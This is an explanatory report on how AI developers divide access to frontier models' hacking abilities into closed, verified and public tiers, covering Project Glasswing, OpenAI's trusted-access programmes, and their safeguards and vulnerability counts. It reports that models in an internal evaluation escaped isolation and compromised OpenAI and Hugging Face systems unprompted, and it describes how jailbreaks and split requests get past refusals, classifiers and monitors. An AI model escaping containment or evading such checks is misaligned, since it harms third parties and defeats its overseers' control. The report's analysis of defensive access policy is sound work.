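# Who gets AI hacking ability: closed, verified and public access to frontier models' cybersecurity capabilities

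## Why access to AI hacking ability is divided into tiers

Under tiered access, the developer of a language model gives some customers more help than others with finding and attacking weaknesses in computer systems. The developers of the strongest models adopted this approach in 2026. In February OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Its rival Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, under the name Project Glasswing, instead of selling it to everyone. Ordinary customers of either company get a model with safeguards against most offensive security work. Vetted customers may get the same model with fewer safeguards, or a stronger model.

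Companies have to sort customers into tiers because defenders and attackers of computer systems do much the same work with the same tools until quite a late stage.

### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. Suppose a program opens image files that each state the size of their picture, and it sets aside that much memory without checking that the picture will fit. If a file understates the size, the program writes past the end of that memory. Usually the program just crashes, but an attacker who controls exactly what it writes, and where, may be able to make it run their own instructions. An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control.

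Attackers often need to combine several exploits into what is called an exploit chain. Web browsers, for example, handle untrusted files inside a sandbox, a compartment with few privileges. An attacker who takes over the browser's image reader still needs another exploit to get out of the sandbox and perhaps a third to gain full control of the machine.

Developers fix a vulnerability with a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. They have to write, test and release the patch, and then every user has to install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so it has no patch. Even after a patch is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what changed, then attack machines that have not been updated.

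Attackers and defenders both search code for flaws, discard false alarms and work out which crashes could give an attacker control. Both often build an exploit to confirm this. Their work differs only after that, when the defender reports and fixes the flaw and the attacker uses it to break in. Some defenders are paid to attack systems. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and red teams are authorised to imitate an attacker against an organisation.

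OpenAI's account of its model GPT-6 Cyber illustrates how much of the work attackers and defenders share. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the company said that the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. OpenAI also sent 304 critical Linux findings to the kernel's maintainers, with proposed patches. This work was defensive, but the exploits it produced would also have been useful to intruders.

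### One request, sent by three people

A model might receive this message: "Here is the source code of an image library and a file that crashes it. Prove that this bug is exploitable."

The sender might be on the security team of the company that makes the library. The team has hundreds of crash reports and few engineers, and a working exploit would make this bug a top priority. Telling them that the bug "may be exploitable" is useless because they already knew that.

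The sender might also be a penetration tester who doesn't own the library but was hired by a client that uses it. Her contract lets her attack certain machines on certain dates. The client's IT staff insist that the crash is harmless, and a demonstration would settle the dispute.

The sender could also be a criminal who has found the library inside a product that hospitals use. If he sends the same request and files, a model that answers him will produce the same exploit.

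A product team, a security tester and a criminal can all ask an AI model about a software flaw in nearly the same words, which makes the request dual-use. Asking users to explain their purpose does not help much, because anyone can type "I am authorised to test this system". A developer that relies on the text alone can answer everyone, which helps the criminal, or refuse everyone, which leaves the product team and the tester without help. It can also have the model explain the flaw and suggest a repair but leave out the working exploit. That serves the product team fairly well but the tester badly, and it still saves the criminal some work.

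A request for code to encrypt a named hospital's files and display a ransom note is plainly malicious, and a question about how to install a patch is harmless whoever sends it. Many requests fall between these two, and judging them depends on facts outside the conversation: who the sender is, who owns the system, whether the owner agreed, and where the exploit goes next. OpenAI has drawn the same conclusion, saying in a statement quoted by TechRound that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the trust signals around the user and the level of access.

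Verifying users' identities does not prevent all misuse, because a genuine tester can use the model to attack a system outside her contract, and a thief can take over her account.

### The tiers and what varies between them

Three kinds of access have resulted. Companies use different names for their programmes and often change those names, so this report uses plain terms.

- **Closed tier:** access for a small set of organisations that the developer, sometimes with a government, selects or reviews one by one.
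- **Verified tier:** access with reduced safeguards for applicants who prove identity and legitimate security work against published criteria.
- **Public tier:** what any ordinary customer gets, with the full cyber safeguards on.

A single programme can include more than one tier. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, it used automated identity checks for individuals and offered more permissive models to a limited set of organisations. It later added further levels for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders.

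Access tiers can differ in five ways. One is the model. OpenAI gave customers in the highest tiers of its programme a different model from everyone else, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had fine-tuned (trained further) for extra cyber capability. Another is the safeguards, which can differ even when the model is the same. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its hacking scores for the flagship model GPT-6 Astra reflect the access given under Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, and not the default configuration.

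A know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice taken from banking, verifies who a customer is before service begins. It can be a quick automated check of one person's documents or a slow review of a whole organisation. Permitted purpose is separate from identity, since a firm may pass every identity check and still be allowed to attack only its own software.

The last is monitoring, meaning what the developer can see of an account's activity and how long it keeps the record. A patient attacker can split a job into small requests that each look innocent and spread them over many conversations. For this sort of reason, OpenAI worked on safeguards for Astra that take account of context across conversations. Some customers' prompts contain unreleased code or details of their own security weaknesses, so they ask for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer does not store their prompts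 or the answers. A developer that grants ZDR can still block a request as it arrives, but it cannot later search past requests for a pattern.

A developer can adjust each of these five independently, and often loosens one while tightening another. For example, it may relax the safeguards for a customer who provides stronger proof of identity and accepts closer monitoring.

### Refusals and classifiers

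"Safeguards" covers two mechanisms, refusals and classifiers. In a refusal, the model declines a request because its developer trained it to. The tendency to decline is stored in the same parameters as the knowledge of how to write exploits. A classifier is a separate automated system that checks prompts and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. It may cut off an answer after the model has written half of a working exploit.

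An attacker can get around a model's refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to avoid triggering the model's trained reluctance. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These prompts come from people or programs trying to break the model, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. But roughly one attempt in twelve got past the better model's refusals, which is why OpenAI adds classifiers as a second layer. A third layer, offline detection, looks for abuse after it has happened.

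Classifiers are also easier for a developer to adjust than refusals. The developer can switch a classifier off for one approved account, or tighten it for all accounts, without changing the model. Changing refusals normally takes more training, which is one reason a company might build a separate version for defenders. This distinction is starting to become less clear, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes a model trained to adjust its own refusals, so that it turns down a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

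Activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity, rather than text, while it produces an answer. OpenAI added them to its defences against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company uses them to monitor its own research. The detectors run at every token (a word or fragment of a word) the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. OpenAI says this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That figure is for internal work, where the concern is what the model does unprompted, but it suggests that close monitoring takes substantial computing power.

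A tester with a contract gains nothing if the company lifts either the classifier or the model's own refusals but the other still blocks the work. Both mechanisms also stop people they should let through. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, and might catch tasks that seem unrelated to security.

### Structured access and differential access

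The idea of controlling how people use a model, instead of whether it is published, is older than any of these programmes. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that the debate over which research results AI developers should publish was too narrow. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can let people use it in certain ways without giving them the file. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved users access over the internet under its rules.

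Shevlane argued that sharing only part of the "how-to" knowledge behind a dual-use technology cannot restrict it to good uses, because users will know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Medical records are different, because one can disclose some facts and hold back others. A developer also cannot take information back once it has shared it. If the developer instead offers the model as a service on its own servers, it can monitor how people use the model, shut out those who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

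Shevlane divided controls on use into software controls and procedural controls on access. To keep a language model from giving medical diagnoses, a developer could remove medical text from its training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who wants it for diagnosis. Refusals and classifiers are software controls, while identity checks and permitted purposes are procedural. Shevlane added that neither kind works unless the developer also stops users from modifying or reproducing the model, because a user with a copy can retrain it to remove the safeguards. Open-weight models have this problem because anyone can download their parameters and run them outside the developer's control.

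Structured access is mainly about preventing harm. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, turned the idea towards helping one side win. In a 2025 report it proposed "differential access", a strategy of shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* sets out three approaches, which become more restrictive as the capability becomes more dangerous:

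- **Promote Access**, for lower-risk capabilities, aims at the widest possible adoption through open access and active encouragement.
- **Manage Access**, for medium-risk capabilities, combines controlled distribution with priority for certain defenders.
- **Deny by Default**, for higher-risk capabilities, restricts them to select defenders.

Even Deny by Default is meant to give some defenders the capability. Withholding it from all of them would also be dangerous, since attackers may find a similar capability in open models slightly behind the frontier, steal it, or build it themselves. In the most extreme version, only the developer and governments would have access, and the operator might run penetration tests for other organisations without letting them use the model.

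The closed tier corresponds well to Deny by Default, and the verified tier to Manage Access. The public tier fits Promote Access less closely because public customers can use the model, but safeguards restrict its most dangerous abilities. A developer may therefore be promoting access to the model's help with repairs while denying access to its help with exploits.

Researchers who wrote the 2025 report have since judged the companies' programmes against it in Lawfare. They contrasted Anthropic's small cohort with OpenAI's preference for broader distribution and graduated safeguards, and found that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into defensive capacity where organisations need it most. IAPS's follow-up, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, adds that developers design these schemes without a full view of the threats, which governments with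 classified intelligence see better. Both criticisms concern who ends up protected, which admission rules alone cannot determine.

### When a model is dangerous enough

A developer needs a way to decide when a model calls for these measures. OpenAI uses two levels, which version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines for cybersecurity. In the definitions below, a "hardened" target is one whose owners have strengthened it against attack.

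| Level | The model can do either of these things | What OpenAI requires of itself |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Safeguards against misuse before external deployment; safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment; security controls during development |
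| Critical | With tools and no human intervention, find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems; or devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

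The High level thus covers an increase in the kinds of attack that already happen, while Critical covers attacks without ready precedent. The framework aims to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and much ordinary cybercrime falls below that. OpenAI also makes the decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, its leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

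For the Critical level, the table sets a condition for continuing development but no ready-made standard for release. OpenAI gave more detail on 1 September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, its first model at that level. Its post said the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. The post restated the two Critical conditions in nearly the same words as in 2025. Those conditions may change, because OpenAI had said in August that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the change as a rewrite.

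### What the models could do by 2026

The ratings rose because the models improved quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. In such an exercise, the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI said at the time that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High and opened Trusted Access for Cyber.

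Capture-the-flag exercises are puzzles with a known solution, and a high score on them does not prove that a model could break into a well-run company. Later evidence is stronger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an exploit chain against a hardened browser. When the browser opened a single file, the chain escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host machine.

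All of this comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and a company can gain from having its products thought formidable. The Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, however, had a real victim. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. This makes it hard to argue that the ability exists only on benchmarks.

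Capability seems to have forced the change, at least at OpenAI, where the link is fairly direct. Once OpenAI treats a model as High, its own framework requires it to guard against misuse before release, but safeguards strict enough to stop the criminal with the image library would also stop the tester and the product team. Giving access to some people by name is one way to avoid this. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. How much defenders benefit depends on how long attackers take to obtain comparable models, and on how many flaws the people with early access find and patch before then.

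## Project Glasswing: access for a named list of organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It had chosen organisations to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. The announcement offered ordinary companies no way to apply.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

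Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. In the weeks before the post, the company had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human steering. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video-processing component of many programs, for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model chained several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic chose striking examples, but the maintainers had already patched all three,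 so outsiders could examine them.

Anthropic held the model back because it could not reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less risky model first, and eventually wanted to let customers use models of this class at scale. On 22 May, it added in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models.

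The company also assumed that its lead would be short. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. On that forecast, an organisation admitted in April had roughly 8 to 14 months to fix its code. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months after the forecast, so at least one rival seems to have been quicker than forecast, though it also put safeguards on its model.

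### Who was invited, and for what work

The launch partners besides Anthropic were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the launch post.

The post gives no formal admission criteria, but it says that the partners' systems make up a very large part of the world's "shared cyberattack surface", meaning the software through which attackers could reach many victims at once. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, for example, everyone who installs the update benefits. In June Anthropic gave a more definite criterion, which was that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100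 million people.

This criterion measures the damage an attack would do, not how much the organisation needs help. A regional hospital with one overworked administrator may need help badly, but an attack on it would affect far fewer than 100 million people. The company that makes the hospital's software might qualify.

Partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own foundational systems, and the 40 or so further organisations could scan open-source software as well as their own. Anthropic expected four kinds of work:

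- searching source code for vulnerabilities
- testing compiled programs without seeing their source
- securing endpoints, the laptops, servers and other devices on a network
- penetration testing

Some of this work involves attacking systems with permission. Anthropic had not yet built safeguards that could distinguish a permitted attack from a criminal one, so it relied mainly on its choice of partners.

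Anthropic also asked partners to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. The sharing terms seem to have been tighter at first. By late May, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, Anthropic had recently allowed partners to share findings more broadly, including with regulators and open-source maintainers. This matters because a bank that finds a flaw in a library it did not write can do little about it until it tells the library's maintainers.

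### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic announced it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) put the new total at roughly 200. Some of the new members came from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, industries the first group had barely covered. Many were companies or nonprofits whose code other organisations and governments rely on.

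Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received access. The announcement does not list these requirements, but they are needed because an intruder in a partner's network might be able to use the model through the partner's account, or copy the partner's list of unpatched flaws and use it to choose targets. Each new member adds another network where this could happen.

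Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. By August it was saying that it admitted new members together with its US government partners. In October it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and moved existing members to that programme's least restricted tier.

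The June announcement named none of the new members, so only press reports identify the public bodies among them, and these reports differ. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the military alliance NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reports that ENISA was only due to receive access, with the terms apparently still being negotiated. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic had agreed, or nearly agreed, to admit ENISA, and that the agency may not have begun using the model by early June.

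### Findings without the model

On 21 August Anthropic opened a second route to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, by letting customers on its Enterprise plans use the model for scans in Claude Security. This product scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, so customers get some of the model's results without getting the model itself. Anthropic had launched Claude Security in the spring with its publicly available models, and in the first three weeks customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

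Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how customers use the product. An administrator switches it on, and a user picks a code repository. Mythos 5 scans the repository and returns a list of findings, each with the type of weakness, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. Users who want to work on a fix interactively do so with whichever models their organisation already has. A person must review and approve every patch.

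Anthropic argues that the danger is greatest when a user can talk to the model directly and steer it. A customer of Claude Security cannot reply to a finding with "now write the exploit". Anthropic is working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way, so that a hospital or utility could benefit through a tool it already runs. In these products, the model works in the background on a fixed task, and the customer sees only the patch or the alert.

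This probably reduces the risk, though Anthropic has not published a measurement of how much. A detailed finding still saves an attacker some work. Anthropic says the scans are for code the customer owns, but does not explain in its announcement how it checks this. Anyone can copy an open-source library into their own repository. An attacker who did so would need an Enterprise account and would have to write the exploit some other way.

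Because Claude Security returns findings and fixes but no working exploits, it suits a product team much better than a penetration tester.

### What the partners found

Anthropic reported on 22 May, about a month into the project, that most of the roughly 50 initial partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Together they had found more than 10,000, a total the company repeated in June. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

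Anthropic reported much larger numbers on 6 October. According to CNA, the company said that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more between April and October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, adds that developers had released more than 9,300 patches and that the partner data came from only 33 organisations.

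The 129,000 figure comes from the partners' own counts, which Anthropic collected in a survey. Neither CNA nor Punto Informatico explains what a partner had to do before calling a finding "verified". One company might require a working exploit, and another only an engineer's agreement that the code looks wrong. Outsiders cannot check most of the findings, because the flaws are in private code.

Anthropic called the figures a likely undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. The 33 organisations were about a sixth of the roughly 200 partners, so the total would be about six times higher if the others had found as much on average. But the others may well have found less. Most partners joined in June or later, so they were partners for at most two months of the survey period. Organisations that used the model most may also have been more likely to answer the survey,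 and a few giant software companies could account for much of the total.

The 9,300 patches equal about 7% of the reported vulnerabilities. This figure is rough, because one patch can close several flaws and some partners may have counted their findings but not their fixes. Even so, a large majority of the known flaws probably had no patch when Anthropic published the figures, and they are still dangerous if someone else finds them.

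### What outsiders can count

Anthropic's scans of open-source software are separate from the partners' work, and they are the only part whose progress outsiders can follow. The model flags a possible flaw and estimates its severity. An outside security firm, or sometimes Anthropic, then tries to reproduce the flaw and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real and unfixed, Anthropic writes a report for the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings instead.

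Checking, reporting and patching flaws all take human labour, and far fewer flaws had been patched than found. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and estimated that 6,202 were high or critical in severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, judging 1,587 to be real and confirming 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and 75 of these had patches.

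Anthropic gave three reasons why the last figure was low. The usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before publication had barely begun, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had too many reports to handle before these were added. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

The backlog had grown by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a company that sells vulnerability data, counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since early September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck also found 442 CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck takes the low number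 of exploited flaws as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if defenders were fixing the flaws first.

*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compares this count with Anthropic's dashboard and finds the numbers correct but some of the conclusions wrong. The dashboard shows 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic's report. The 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck also reads "disclosed" as "made public", but on the dashboard it means "reported to maintainers", as Alan Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, had pointed out in May.

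The dashboard's 94.2% "true positive" rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total, and doesn't show how many of the rest are real. Anthropic's definition of a true positive includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The rate therefore measures whether the model found something real, and a maintainer may still consider the report a waste of time.

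The most important mistake is to treat the ledger as a record of the whole project. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's 217 as the outcome of seven months of Glasswing. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, however, nothing appears in the ledger. The main figures therefore measure different things:

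| Figure | Period | What it counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | To 22 May | High or critical flaws in partners' software | About 50 partners |
| At least 129,000 | April to July | "Verified" flaws of all severities in partners' systems | 33 partners, in a survey |
| 23,019 | To 22 May | Possible flaws in open-source software, mostly unchecked | Anthropic, from the model's reports |
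| About 5,500 | April to October | Flaws from the open-source scans, apparently after checking | Anthropic |
| 37,966 | To 2 November | Possible flaws in open-source software, mostly unchecked | Anthropic, from the model's reports |

The count rose from 10,000 to 129,000 partly because the larger number includes flaws of every kind, not just serious ones. Similarly, the open-source count is 5,500 instead of the earlier 23,019 apparently because the smaller number leaves out unchecked reports.

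Part of the criticism still holds after these corrections. Even the higher count of 629 fixes is only about an eighth of the 5,087 findings that KIberblick lists as reported to maintainers. The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that some of the reports were also poor. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described spending hours on five "confirmed" Mythos findings that yielded one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports that curl published, VulnCheck says the project rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl is only one project, and a heavily examined one, so others may have had better results.

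The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was suspicious of the May figures for another reason. He called the project a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic released too few details for anyone to check. Anthropic says that publishing details before the patches are in wide use would put users at risk. Withholding them until then is standard practice for individual flaws, but the company could still explain how its partners verify and count the flaws. Mozilla's result shows a large gain over Anthropic's earlier model, but it is not evidence that Mythos is better than rival models. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, and claims an advantage only on the most sophisticated flaws and on exploiting them.

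### Objections to selection by invitation

A closed list also raises the question of who should choose its members. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure but now also compete on access to models, so AI companies help decide which defenders have the best tools. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Any competitor that Anthropic left out had to use weaker models while it lacked access. Competing with Anthropic did not rule a company out, since Google, which makes rival language models, was also a launch partner.

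Anthropic has a commercial interest in the threat that Glasswing publicises. The Decoder observed that the company in effect sells protection against it through Claude Security. The threat may still be real, but this interest is a reason to want outside checks on the company's figures.

The list can also be criticised for its size and geography. All eleven outside launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and even after June the list covered only a small minority of the world's countries. A government that is not on the list cannot examine the model itself, however worried it is. In the launch post, Anthropic presented the project partly as a matter of national security and wrote that the US and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". This makes it doubtful that the list was ever meant to be open to every country.

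Anthropic argues for starting with large organisations because fixes in their software protect the billions of people who use it. This is a good argument for shared software such as browsers and operating systems, provided that users install the updates. But those fixes don't protect a program that a small water company commissioned ten years ago and nobody else runs. In June Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and said it intended to expand the project's geographical reach much further. Claude Security and the enlarged verification programme are its main attempts to get tools to these groups.

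At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be the best home for such projects in the medium term. Under the October 2026 arrangements, Anthropic and the US government still decide together who enters the tier that Glasswing's members now occupy.

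## The public tier: Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra with cyber safeguards

For the first two months of Project Glasswing, ordinary customers could not use any model of the Mythos class. That changed on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released a new one under two names. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, had safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing's members with the cyber safeguards lifted. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and two days later released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Both companies claim they can sell a model to the public while withholding its most dangerous hacking abilities from nearly all users.

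### One model, two products

Fable and Mythos have identical parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They differ only in the safeguards Anthropic runs around them, so the company can train one model and choose how much each customer can do with it.

Fable performs nearly as well as Mythos outside the restricted subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks. The company attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

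Fable 5.1's safeguards deliberately remove much of its cybersecurity ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes a test in which a model had to turn crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits, with the browser's sandbox absent. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, and the less capable Claude Opus 5 in 131. Fable 5.1 has the same ability as Mythos 5.1, but its safeguards activated throughout Anthropic's cyber tests and passed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 helps with cyber tasks no more than Opus 4.8 does, though this is only true for users who don't get around the safeguards.

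Anthropic has updated the pair twice, and each time it has made the public version less restrictive:

| Version | What changed for the public (Fable) | Who could use Mythos directly for security work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (9 June) | First public model of this class; Opus 4.8 answers requests that the safeguards flag | Glasswing's members |
| 5.1 (1 September) | Users can search source code for flaws; fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch | A small set of vetted organisations |
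| 5.2 (9 November) | About 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, by Anthropic's count | Organisations in the Cyber Verification Program |

Anthropic also temporarily suspended both models between the first two releases, when the US government placed export controls on Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both versions now cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Customers must qualify for the version with fewer safeguards.

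### What happens to a request

Suppose the penetration tester asks Fable to prove that the bug in the image library is exploitable. Anthropic handles it in four steps.

1. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
2. A classifier, which is a separate language model, reads the conversations that the probe has passed on. The system combines the two results to determine whether to block.
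3. If the system blocks Fable's answer, Opus 4.8 answers instead in most of Anthropic's applications, and the user sees a notice. Customers who connect their own software to Fable through Anthropic's API have to set up this transfer themselves.
4. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests and for new jailbreaks.

The tester asked for an exploit, so Opus 4.8 would probably answer her. It might explain the flaw well, but it is worse at building exploits and has its own safeguards.

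SC Media reported the same two screening stages when Fable 5 launched in June. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated red-teaming programs generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model does on its own, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, eligible customers can use the model with zero data retention, so Anthropic has no stored record of their use to search. They can do so until Anthropic finishes building a system that will run automated monitoring on data held by the customer, which would allow monitoring without Anthropic retaining the data.

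OpenAI screens Astra's traffic in a similar way but relies more on the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two systems that back up those refusals. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower "safety reasoner", a language model trained to compare answers with OpenAI's list of threats, blocks the high-risk ones. For some higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also run while Astra writes. If they detect that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text, checks it, and either resumes or blocks it. OpenAI may put an account that keeps triggering these checks under closer monitoring or stricter limits, invite its owner to apply for trusted access, or ban it.

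Fable depends more heavily on its classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, the underlying model, Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. But it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and was readier to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. A user who got past Fable's classifiers would therefore have a slightly better chance of persuading the model that they were authorised to test a system.

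### What the public can still do

Anthropic sorts security work by whether it offers more to attackers or to defenders. From version 5.1 on, Fable's users can do the following:

- write secure code and review existing code
- patch flaws that somebody has already identified
- respond to incidents, which includes sorting through alerts and containing an intruder
- configure systems defensively
- search source code for vulnerabilities

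Anthropic blocks attempts to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software reaches its users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists penetration testing and exploit generation among the tasks that Fable 5.2 blocks. Anthropic also blocks plainly criminal work, such as building ransomware.

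Fable will help search source code for flaws but not compiled programs, which is a rough way to tell defenders from attackers. Anthropic reasons that people who hold a program's source code often work for its maker, while people who examine the compiled version are more often outsiders looking for a way in. But anyone, including a criminal, can download the source code of an open-source library and use Fable to search it for flaws. A hospital that wants to check a program it bought years ago usually has only the compiled version, which Fable will not help it search.

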